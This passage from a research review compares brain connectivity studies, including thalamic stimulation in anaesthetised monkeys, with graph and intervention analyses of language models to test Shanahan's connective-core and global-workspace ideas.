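| Central thalamus, 3 volts | 3 | Higher |
| Central thalamus, 5 volts | 9 | Higher, with the largest rise from stimulation |
| Control site, 3 volts | 0 | Slightly higher |
| Control site, 5 volts | 0 | No significant change |

During 5-volt stimulation of the central thalamus, both monkeys opened their eyes and moved their limbs. The researchers could no longer distinguish the distribution of the seven brain states from that seen in waking. Only this condition activated both the anterior and the posterior cingulate cortex, two parts of Shanahan's midline core.

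The monkeys also regained a response to complex patterns of sound. The researchers played short sequences of tones. Occasionally a sequence contained an odd tone (a local violation) or broke the overall pattern of sequences (a global violation). Brains can detect local violations without consciousness, but a widespread response to global ones is a marker of conscious access. Under strong central stimulation, global violations again activated prefrontal, parietal and temporal areas. The researchers didn't run this test with the control site.

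These results are striking but come from two animals. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* also reports restored brain function after thalamic stimulation, but it analyses the same recordings, so it is not a replication. Strong stimulation also raised heart rate and blood pressure, which can affect fMRI signals. In the 2026 study, integrated information tracked arousal better than the other measures. Four measures together explained 57 per cent of the variation in arousal, and integrated information contributed 51 per cent of the explained variation.

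Other experiments confirm that the thalamus can change an animal's state. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* reviews two in which stimulating central thalamic nuclei roused anaesthetised monkeys. But in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) lowered consciousness in macaques by stimulating the central lateral thalamus. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that rapid stimulation of this nucleus increased arousal, while slow stimulation stopped an animal's behaviour.

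In patients, the benefits have been smaller. *Clinical and neurophysiological effects of central thalamic deep brain stimulation* describes one person who received stimulation eight years after losing consciousness. Functional connectivity increased, and the patient's swallowing and ability to follow objects with the eyes improved. But objective gains in consciousness were limited, and brain activity remained well below healthy levels. Thakker, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *What are the neural networks that have been modulated*, found mixed evidence across clinical trials of brain stimulation. Severely injured patients may lack the intact pathways that stimulation can use in a monkey under propofol.

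### Relays and switches below the cortex

The thalamus could sustain consciousness by carrying signals between cortical regions, as a hub in the core would. Alternatively, it could make the cortex responsive enough to exchange signals along its own pathways, without carrying those signals itself.

The wiring of the central thalamus gives limited support to the first idea. Luppi and colleagues simulated stimulation of both thalamic sites in a model of the anaesthetised macaque brain, where the sites differed only in their connections to the cortex. Average integrated information rose from 0.048 to 0.148 when they stimulated the central site and to 0.135 when they stimulated the control site. The control site therefore produced 87 per cent of the central site's effect in the model, but almost none of it in the monkeys. Other properties of the central thalamus must also matter, such as its cell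 types or its inputs from the brainstem.

The brainstem is the clearest example of a region that acts as a switch for consciousness. According to *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, brainstem damage usually causes immediate coma, but people can also lose consciousness when the brainstem is intact. The wiring map by Schulte and colleagues includes hubs in both the brainstem and the thalamus. A region can have many connections because it adjusts arousal throughout the brain, so a subcortical hub need not carry the contents of coalitions.

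Different parts of the thalamus may also have different functions, which is another reason not to treat it as a single hub. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* links unconsciousness caused by drugs and unconsciousness caused by injury to different parts of the thalamus.

### Cause, sign or side effect

Thalamic stimulation restores both wakefulness and activity in the midline hubs, but the thalamus could affect each separately, so this doesn't show that the hubs wake the animal. Luppi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the drug carbachol, applied to the frontal cortex, woke rats from sevoflurane anaesthesia, so the cortex can also influence an animal's state. But the frontal cortex is only one candidate for part of the connective core, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of its hubs.

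Evidence from hub damage is also mixed. *Brain hubs in lesion models* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2017) studied 96 patients with brain damage and found areas where lesions strongly affected the functional network. Damage to some of these areas was associated with a more integrated network, while damage to others changed it in a different way. The study concerned network organisation, not loss of consciousness. A patient who stays conscious after losing one hub would not refute Shanahan's theory, because he expected alternative routes. Stronger evidence against it would be a patient who could still combine skills in new ways after losing most of the core.

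Hub loss also does not track consciousness exactly. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Brain dynamics exhibit scale-dependent reversibility during consciousness transitions*, recorded from rats as they lost and regained consciousness under propofol. During recovery, the changes in connectivity between pairs of regions largely reversed, but the organisation of the whole brain followed a different path from the one it took during loss of consciousness. Regaining consciousness therefore need not depend on reversing every change in the network.

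On present evidence, weaker coupling among the midline hubs is an imperfect sign of unconsciousness. It occurs with both propofol and brain injury, and some of it reverses on waking. But findings with ketamine and in conscious patients with disrupted networks show that hub measures can mislead. The losses in sensory cortex may be side effects of disconnection from the surroundings. Nobody has shown that failure of the cortical hubs causes unconsciousness. To test that, researchers could wake an anaesthetised monkey by stimulating its central thalamus while silencing the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex. If the monkey opened its eyes but no longer showed a widespread response to global violations, the stimulation would have restored arousal without the awareness that Shanahan attributes to the core.

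## Graph measurements of artificial neural networks

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial neural network, record every unit while the network runs, and switch off any part of it. This avoids the errors of tractography, which infers the brain's wiring from scans. But researchers must still choose which parts of the network to treat as nodes and what to count as a link, and these choices can determine whether the network has obvious hubs or none.

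### Choosing the nodes and links

Most of the recent studies concern large language models, which are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The first contains several attention heads, which gather information from the streams of earlier tokens and add it to the current token's stream. The second, the multilayer perceptron, contains thousands of neurons that respond to patterns in the stream and add their output to it.

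A node can be an attention head, a neuron, a single number in the residual stream, a whole matrix of weights, or an "expert", one of the separate groups of neurons in some models. Researchers also train auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity in terms of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons describe the activity just as sparsely. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

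A link in the graph can be a weight, a correlation or a causal effect. Weights show what one part could do to another, while correlations show which parts tend to be active together. To find a causal effect, a researcher changes one part and measures what happens elsewhere. Shanahan defines broadcast as influence, so causal effects would be the best links for testing his theory, but most studies use correlations.

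### A network in which every head is equal

A transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads has 384 heads. Whatever a head adds to the residual stream is available to every head in the later layers, so any two heads in different layers are linked. The 384 heads form 384 × 383 / 2 = 73,536 pairs. Of these, 24 × 120 = 2,880 are within a layer, which leaves 70,656 links.

Each head has 368 links, so none is a hub. The mean path length is 1.04 and the clustering coefficient is 0.96, about the same as in a random network with as many links. The rich-club coefficient cannot pick out a club of well-connected heads, because all heads have the same degree. These figures would be the same before training, so they do not measure what the model has learned.

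If the residual stream counts as a node, the graph instead has a single hub linked to every head. That resembles the layout that needs the least wiring for Shanahan's 1,000 processes, in which one hub connects them all. But this hub also exists before training, and the graph doesn't show whether heads compete for it.

More informative structure appears only when the links differ in strength, either because training strengthened some of them or because the model uses some more than others.

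### Earlier work on designed networks

Before large language models became the main subject, researchers often varied a network's wiring themselves. In 2019 Saining Xie and colleagues used random graphs, including Watts and Strogatz's small-world graphs, to wire networks that recognised images. Some performed about as well as hand-designed networks. In 2020 Jiaxuan You, Xie and two colleagues found that image networks were most accurate when their wiring had intermediate clustering and path length. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking Inside LLMs* that such graphs mainly describe a network's design, not the relationships that develop during training.

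In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues trained recurrent networks whose units had positions in space, and penalized long connections. The networks became modular and small-world. This supports the idea that saving wiring can produce both properties, but a network can have both without a connective core.

### Communities of attention heads

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, treated attention heads as the counterparts of brain regions. They calculated structural connectivity from the weights alone. For an earlier head A and a later head B, they multiplied the matrix for what A writes to the residual stream by the matrix for what B reads from it, and measured the size of the product. The result is zero if A writes only in directions that B does not read. They added up the results for B's queries, keys and values.

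To estimate functional connectivity, Li and colleagues ran varied text through the model, measured how much each head added to the residual stream at each token, and correlated these amounts between heads. This is roughly like scanning a person at rest. But heads in the same layer read the same stream, which greatly inflates the correlations between them, so they removed the part of each head's activity that followed the overall size of the stream.

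GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, had a modularity of 0.176. Modularity measures how much more connection weight lies within groups of nodes than chance would predict. A network of the same design with random weights scored 0.008, so most of the community structure comes from training. The communities also partly matched the roles of 26 heads in a circuit that predicts whose name should complete a sentence, which earlier researchers had found by intervening on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the communities and the heads' seven roles was 0.37 to 0.41, compared with about 0.17 for shuffled roles.

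The strength of a structural link poorly predicted functional connectivity. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 1,024 heads, the correlation between the two was 0.075, so structure accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the variation, compared with 62 per cent in Hagmann and colleagues' map of the human cortex. Shanahan treats the brain's wiring as good evidence of how influence flows, but a transformer's weights seem to be much weaker evidence. However, functional connectivity measures correlation rather than influence, so the weights could be more closely related to influence than these figures suggest.

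Li and colleagues mention "hub heads" in the trained weights. They do not test whether these heads connect different communities or have especially strong links with one another. Their graph also omits the neurons.

### Small worlds and connector heads

Huang and colleagues also used heads as nodes, but linked those that responded similarly to a set of reasoning questions. They kept the strongest 25 per cent of possible links and compared each network with random ones in which each head kept the same number of links. They calculated a small-world index like the one in the pigeon study, but used global efficiency instead of path length.

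On the easier questions, the index ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B. Five of the six models scored above 1, which makes them small worlds, and models with a higher index gave the correct answers higher probabilities. The larger models in each family also scored higher on both measures, so size could explain the relationship. In Pythia-6.9B, the index for harder questions rose from 0.46 to 1.19 during training as performance improved. The model's size stayed the same, so it can't explain this relationship, but other changes during training could.

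Their most relevant result for Shanahan is that the heads most important to Llama-3.2-3B's performance tended to connect mainly within a few communities, whereas the members of a connective core should link many. The team identified communities in the model and calculated a "bridge score" for each head, a weighted version of the participation index. Of the most important quarter of heads, 89 per cent scored at or below the median, compared with 37 per cent of the rest.

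The formula may exaggerate this difference. A head with no remaining links would get the highest possible score, 1, although it bridges nothing. If many unimportant heads lost all their links when the team discarded the weaker links, the score would partly separate connected heads from isolated ones.

Huang and colleagues then used the scores to decide which weights to remove, protecting heads with low bridge scores or strong links inside their own communities. With 70 per cent of the weights removed from Llama-3.2-3B, their method reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 70.7 to about 50. In tests on Qwen3-8B, using the scores only to divide the removals among layers worked better than using them only to choose among heads. Much of the benefit may therefore come from protecting the right layers.

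### Why similar activity looks like clustering

Networks based on correlation tend to look clustered even if their nodes never communicate. Suppose node A's activity correlates at 0.9 with node B's, and B's correlates at 0.9 with node C's. The correlation between A and C must then be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. A researcher who draws a link for every correlation above 0.6 will therefore always link A and C, completing a triangle, even if the two have no direct connection.

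Rewired networks that keep only each node's degree don't obey this rule, so a model's network can easily be more clustered than they are. Other measures of similarity can have the same problem. High similarity doesn't guarantee a small world, as Llama-3.2-1B shows, because a clustered network can also break into separate pieces. A high clustering ratio by itself is weak evidence that a model's communication is organised in any particular way.

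Li and colleagues' random-weight control is better because it applies the same correlation method to an untrained network. Another of their controls scrambles the timing of each head's activity separately, which destroys the relationships between heads but preserves each head's rhythm.

### Features that are active together

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used learned features as nodes. They studied two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The features came from transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce what a multilayer perceptron does. Each layer had 16,384 features, and they linked those that were active together in a million tokens of educational web text.

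Both models had four properties that researchers also report in the cortex: small-world organisation, modules, hubs, and a difference between structural and functional connectivity. The hubs were "scale-free", meaning that a few features had very many links and most had few, but this does not show whether the hubs were linked to one another. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025), which compares transformers with brain networks, uses variation in degree as a sign of hubs, so it does not show this either.

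Looking for a core inside one layer is also a problem because features in the same layer respond to the stream in parallel and do not send signals to one another. Two features that are often active together may both respond to French text, for example, without either affecting the other. A hub in such a network is a feature that is often active alongside many others. To show that it broadcasts, researchers would have to follow its effects into later layers. Deng and Jin report that the coupling between layers changes with depth and passes through a "broadcast" regime. That regime may be a better place to look for a core than the hubs within each layer.

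### Disabling the hubs

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, found hubs whose removal severely damages a model. Each node, which they call a neuron, is one number in the hidden state that passes between layers. They measured how these numbers correlated with one another as models processed text. A simple program could predict perplexity much better from the correlations than from activity levels. In GPT-2, the correlations explained 91 per cent of the variation in perplexity, while activity levels explained about 40 per cent.

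Zheng and colleagues then averaged the correlation networks over many texts for two Qwen2.5 models and chose the 50 nodes with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in the network for every individual text. They call this a default network, by analogy with the patterns that persist across tasks in the human brain.

To test whether the hubs mattered, researchers set 1 per cent of the nodes in a middle layer to zero and gave the model a broad test of knowledge. In the largest model, this disabled about 51 of the 5,120 numbers in the hidden state.

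| Nodes disabled (1 per cent) | Fall in accuracy in five Qwen2.5 models |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Less than 1% |
| Highest activity | At least 20% |
| Highest degree | 45% in the smallest model, rising to 70% in the largest |

This is the strongest evidence here that hubs in an artificial network affect its performance. The comparison with highly active nodes suggests that the damage doesn't come only from removing the largest activations. The stability of the hubs also favours fixed hubs over routing that changes with content.

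It is not yet known whether these hubs are connector hubs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested for modules or small-world organisation, and without knowing the modules, they cannot tell which hubs link them. A large group of nodes that all respond to the same property of the text would have high degrees, just as regions in a large brain module do. Setting such nodes to zero could damage performance by removing information that every later layer uses, or by putting the model into a state it never normally enters, and neither kind of damage would show that the hubs let separate processes combine.

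A smaller result points the other way. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) looked for particular heads that send information to neurons that respond to rare tokens, and found none. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced these neurons' activity by 45 to 50 per cent, but the signals came through many heads in several layers. The model seems to have no small set of hub heads, at least for this function.

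### Specialists in language models

A connective core needs separate processes to connect. The best evidence for such processes in artificial neural networks comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In people, each of these four abilities depends on a different brain network.

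Each task used pairs of slightly different problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, the team multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by the estimated effect of that activity on the answer. They then selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and compared the lists. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same area and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different areas.

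The researchers then replaced the selected neurons' activity with the activity those same neurons had on the other version of the problem. This is less disruptive than setting the activity to zero, though both methods gave similar results.

| Source of the disabled neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Fall in accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Less than 0.5 points |
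| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on the ability to solve the problems, not just on the words used in them.

This is good evidence of modularity, but it links neurons to tasks, not to one another, so it can't reveal a rich club. It does limit where a core might be, because if the same few neurons carried the deciding information in every task, they would have appeared on all the lists and raised the overlap between areas. Neurons that only open routes could have been missed, because their activity might be the same in both versions of a problem. The core could also consist of attention heads, which the lists don't include.

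Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into as many as 20 modules. Their method assigns each neuron only to its main module. This makes the modules easier to interpret, but the division alone doesn't show which neurons connect them.

### Shared skills and shared signals

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) examine connections between communities. Their nodes, which they call modules, are the weight matrices in three models of the Llama 2 family, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions to estimate which matrices mattered for which skills, and asked ChatGPT to list the skills each question required. They linked two matrices if both mattered for the same skills.

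These links are a poor measure of communication between matrices. If one skill depends on ten matrices, all ten are linked to one another, giving 45 links even if few signals pass between them. Bhandari and colleagues found some matrices with links spread across several communities. This means that those matrices support a wide range of skills, but they don't necessarily carry influence from one community to another.

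The communities also had limited practical importance. Groups of skills in the models matched the standard categories of human cognition no better than chance. Retraining only the matrices in a relevant community changed their weights the most, but it had no clear accuracy advantage over retraining the same number of random matrices, and retraining all the matrices worked best.

Bhandari and colleagues compare this arrangement to the brains of birds and small mammals, citing Shanahan's 2012 paper, and contrast it with the small-world human brain. The pigeon map gives little support for that contrast, since the pigeon's forebrain is also a small-world network.

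Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, estimated directed links between layers. They grouped the learned features of Gemma2-2B into 270 "parcels" according to the tasks that activated them. Parcels involved in perception and other basic functions were more connected than those involved in higher-level functions. In the brain, by contrast, most proposed members of the connective core lie outside the sensory areas. But the order of the layers could explain part of this difference, because basic functions may depend more on early layers, which have more later layers to send signals to.

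### The missing test for a core

The studies use similar terms for different findings. In the table, "not tested" means that the property was not part of the main analysis.

| Study | Nodes | Basis of links | Small world | Modules | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Attention heads | Weights or correlations | Not tested | Yes | Some heads have much stronger links |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads | Similar activity | Five of six models | Used to score heads | Important heads are rarely connectors |
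| Deng and Jin | Learned features | Active together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Numbers in the hidden state | Correlations | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, and disabling them does great damage |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Shared skills | Not tested | Yes | Some matrices span communities |
| Han and colleagues | Neurons | Shared tasks | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |

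None of these studies reports a rich-club coefficient among its main results, and none shows a set of connector hubs with unusually dense links to one another. The hubs found by Zheng and colleagues and the modules found by Han and colleagues come from different models, with different kinds of node, so they can't be combined into a connective core.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes the missing test but reports no experiments. It argues that researchers should state their nodes, links and random comparison networks in advance, because otherwise a result may mainly reflect how they processed the data. It predicts that well-connected heads, neurons or features will form a rich club, with more links to one another than expected from their degrees, and that this club will include more of the model's important parts than expected by chance. The prediction fails if the normalised rich-club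 coefficient is no higher than 1, or if the overlap with important parts is no greater than chance.

For a first test, it suggests using heads as nodes and measuring how much changing one head affects another. The random networks should keep the order of the layers and the number of links between each pair of layers. In the transformer with 24 layers, a head in the first layer can send signals to 368 others, while one in the last layer can send them to none. If a random tenth of the possible links were active, first-layer heads would have about 37 outgoing links each and would look like broadcasters. Rewiring without regard to layers would also create links from later layers to earlier ones, which the model can't have.

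For networks with directed links, *Higher-order rich clubs and configuration models on general directed hypergraphs* (2026) uses random networks that preserve each node's incoming and outgoing links separately. *How Rich is the Rich-Club?* (2026) points out that a club can be denser than expected even as its members have fewer and fewer links inside it as the threshold rises. A very small group can therefore have a high coefficient. To count as Shanahan's core, the group would also need links that spread across the model's modules.

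Even then, a transformer would differ from the brain because signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones while it processes a token, so no two heads can influence each other in both directions. A later head can influence an earlier one only by changing the text the model produces and then reads back. Shanahan's coalitions consist of processes that continuously affect each other. A graph of a single pass could reveal hubs that relay influence, but to look for such coalitions, researchers would have to follow causal effects over many generated tokens.

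## Intervention experiments on language models

In two studies from 2026, researchers looked for a workspace in language models and tested what they found by changing the models' internals. In January, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Shanahan, reported a synergistic core in the middle layers of several models. In July, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a set of internal patterns that unusually many parts of a model read and write.

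### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied Luppi and colleagues' brain-scan method to language models, with attention heads in place of brain regions. For one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Each model answered prompts ranging from grammar corrections to a dialogue in which one character comforts another. At each of the 100 tokens in an answer, the researchers recorded the norm, or length, of the list of numbers each head produced. For example, an output of (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

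This gave a series of 100 values for each head. For each pair of heads, the team calculated persistent synergy (information about the pair's future that only the two together provide) and persistent redundancy. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant, as in the brain study.

Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In saved copies of Pythia-1B from many stages of training, it was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone can't explain it. The network of synergistic links had higher global efficiency than that of redundant links, which was more modular. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the human brain.

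### Damaging and training the core

Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding random noise to a quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems most when those heads were the most synergistic and least when they were the most redundant.

Most synergistic heads are in the middle layers, however, while the randomly chosen heads come from every layer. The effects of damaging the core could therefore be due to the heads' synergy or to their position in the model. Comparing high-synergy and low-synergy heads within the same layers would separate the two explanations.

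In the last experiment, researchers tried to improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by training only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half worked best. Its advantage in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant ones.

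These are very large effects by the usual standards, but g depends on how much the runs vary. If accuracy varied by half a percentage point between runs of the same kind, a g of 5.0 would mean a gain of just under 3 points.

With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, the results did not differ significantly between the three halves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy helps a model to generalise, which reinforcement learning encourages, but does not help it to memorise. The two kinds of training also used different problem sets, so the training method may not be the only cause of the different results.

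### What synergy between norms leaves out

A norm measures the size of a head's output to the residual stream but not its direction, so outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have the same norm although they are opposites. Two heads could exchange completely different contents at successive tokens without any change in their norms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold many of a transformer's weights.

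Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the synergistic core reflects only interactions between pairs. Suppose three people each toss a coin, and a light comes on if the number of heads is odd. Any two coins reveal nothing about the light, but all three determine it. A study of pairs would miss this synergy, although a coalition might well depend on interactions among many processes. (Rosas also worked on the January study, so this isn't an outside criticism.)

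The method can therefore show where heads' activity is jointly informative, and the interventions show that those heads matter. Because the measure is statistical, it can't show that one head influences another, and high global efficiency in the synergy network doesn't mean that signals travel along short paths. The study also averages over whole answers, which hides any coalition that forms and breaks up within a single answer.

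### Reading a model with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from content instead. They looked for internal patterns that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes four steps:

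1. Run a text through the model and record the residual stream, h, at one layer and one token.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in h would change the stream at the final layer, for that token and for later ones. These effects form a table called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the matrices over many tokens and 1,000 texts to get one matrix, J, for the layer.
4. Multiply by W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

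Apart from a rescaling step, the result is

scores = W × J × h.

The highest-scoring words are those the pattern tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across texts removes effects that depend on one context. For example, a pattern that raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in each of three texts has an average effect of 0.3. If another pattern raises the score by 0.9 in one text, lowers it by 0.9 in the second and doesn't change it in the third, its average effect is 0.

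The lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so a large enough combination of these directions could reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the stream's variance beyond what random directions could explain.

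The words on the list made sense only in some layers. In roughly the first third of the model, they were mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through, in what Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace layers, they often named things that appeared in neither the text nor the answer. In the last few layers, they were mainly predictions of the next token.

### Swapping one concept for another

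To answer how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream, while leaving everything else alone, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps redirected the model's answer on 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

The effect depended mainly on the J-space. For 90 such questions, the researchers used another method to find the model's representation of the unspoken step, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, changed 61 per cent of the answers. Swapping the rest changed 28 per cent, but only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

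Another test used Spanish passages that never named the language. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
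| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often across tasks, but the model used it in only some of them. In other cases, the task determined whether the information appeared at all. A model that wraps text at a fixed width must keep track of the length of each line, yet the count did not appear in the J-space until the researchers asked for it.

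One direction can also serve several operations. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but none of 48 with numbers, so the shared directions represent some contents much better than others.

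Shanahan argued that processes could influence one another without a common code. The France result suggests that a language model develops something like a common code, at least for countries. Such a code could help processes work together on the first attempt, which his account had most trouble explaining.

### Removing the contents

Shanahan's theory predicts that silencing a connective core should disrupt new combinations of skills more than practised ones. Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing this by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was already likely to output next.

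Performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero under the heaviest removal. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. On mathematics problems, it fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

The results only partly fit Shanahan's prediction. Performance on translation and trivia questions also fell sharply, though neither task seems especially new to a language model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest defining a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need it, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition.

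### Capacity and competition

About 25 J-lens directions were active at once in a typical state, but several may describe the same thing, so the team gave the model lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read were present at any point across all the workspace layers, and one or two in a single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly all of them were present once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The J-space seemed to represent the category through its members.

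When a list changed from animals to colours, the animal words largely disappeared from the J-space after a single colour, which looks like one coalition displacing another. But this doesn't always happen. When the researchers told the model to think about both citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, the two topics appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict.

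Concepts and the results of mental arithmetic overlapped less. Both were present at 9 per cent of the tokens where at least one was present, compared with 29 per cent by chance. Both usually appeared somewhere in the copied sentence, but mostly at different tokens.

Workspace theory also predicts ignition, an all-or-none entry into the workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) objected that an early draft by Gurnee and colleagues had not shown this. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced a country's name in the model's input with a blend of two countries. In early layers, the stream reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the start of the workspace layers, it was usually close to one country or the other, and trials with the same balanced blend split into two groups.

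The switch in the J-space is partial evidence for ignition. Activity outside the J-space also switched, though more slowly, so the switch isn't specific to the proposed workspace. The test also forced a choice between two strong contents, whereas ignition concerns whether a weak content enters the workspace at all. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images of increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold.

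### How widely the model reads and writes the J-space

Broadcast requires many parts of a model to respond to the same content. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in the weights. They fed single directions into the next layer's perceptron and measured the size of its output. They also compared each neuron's input weights with various directions to find the best match. In the table, "features" are directions that an auxiliary network learned, sorted by how closely they align with the J-space.

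| Measurement in the workspace layers | J-space directions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification by the next perceptron (random directions = 1) | Up to about 10 | About 1 for the outputs of single neurons |
| Neurons that best match a J-lens direction, not another neuron's | 60–65% | About 15% in earlier layers; 50% by chance |
| Neurons that best match a feature from the most aligned of six groups | Up to 42% | 6% for the least aligned group; 17% by chance |

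Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read and write J-space patterns as ordinary patterns.

Some of this follows from the method, because the lens selects directions that affect the final layer, and later layers are likely to amplify those directions. But selecting them this way doesn't necessarily make so many separate neurons sensitive to them, so the matching results are better evidence of broadcast than the amplification is.

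Neurons read from the J-space most in the early workspace layers and write to it most in the late ones. Content that enters late has few layers left to influence at that token, so much of the late writing may prepare the next word rather than broadcast information to other processes.

Attention heads carry content between tokens. The team selected the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that passed on J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully, and switched them off. At the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the lens remained, compared with 86 per cent when it switched off random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

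These "broadcast heads" mattered much more in another test. The researchers inserted a concept's direction while the model read a prompt, and asked it to name any thought it detected. It reported the concept in 54 per cent of trials normally and 9 per cent without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads caused no similar drop.

### Replications on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. His replication is part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

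Informal tests with Anthropic's published code on five much smaller models gave mixed results. In two versions of GPT-2, the lens often showed the unspoken step in a two-step question, but swapping that step never redirected the answer in 22 attempts. In three Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, swaps succeeded in 38 to 49 per cent of attempts. The highest rate was in a model that had not been trained as an assistant.

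The GPT-2 result shows that a concept can be readable without the model using it, so a list of words from the lens alone can't establish a workspace. The Qwen3 results suggest that a very large model isn't necessary, though each is based on 8 to 37 questions. Report was also much weaker than in Claude. Across all five models, only two valid answers were visible in the middle layers before the model gave them.

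### Is either structure a connective core?

The synergistic core is a set of components, like Shanahan's connective core, but nobody has shown that its attention heads are connector hubs with strong links to one another, as his definition requires.

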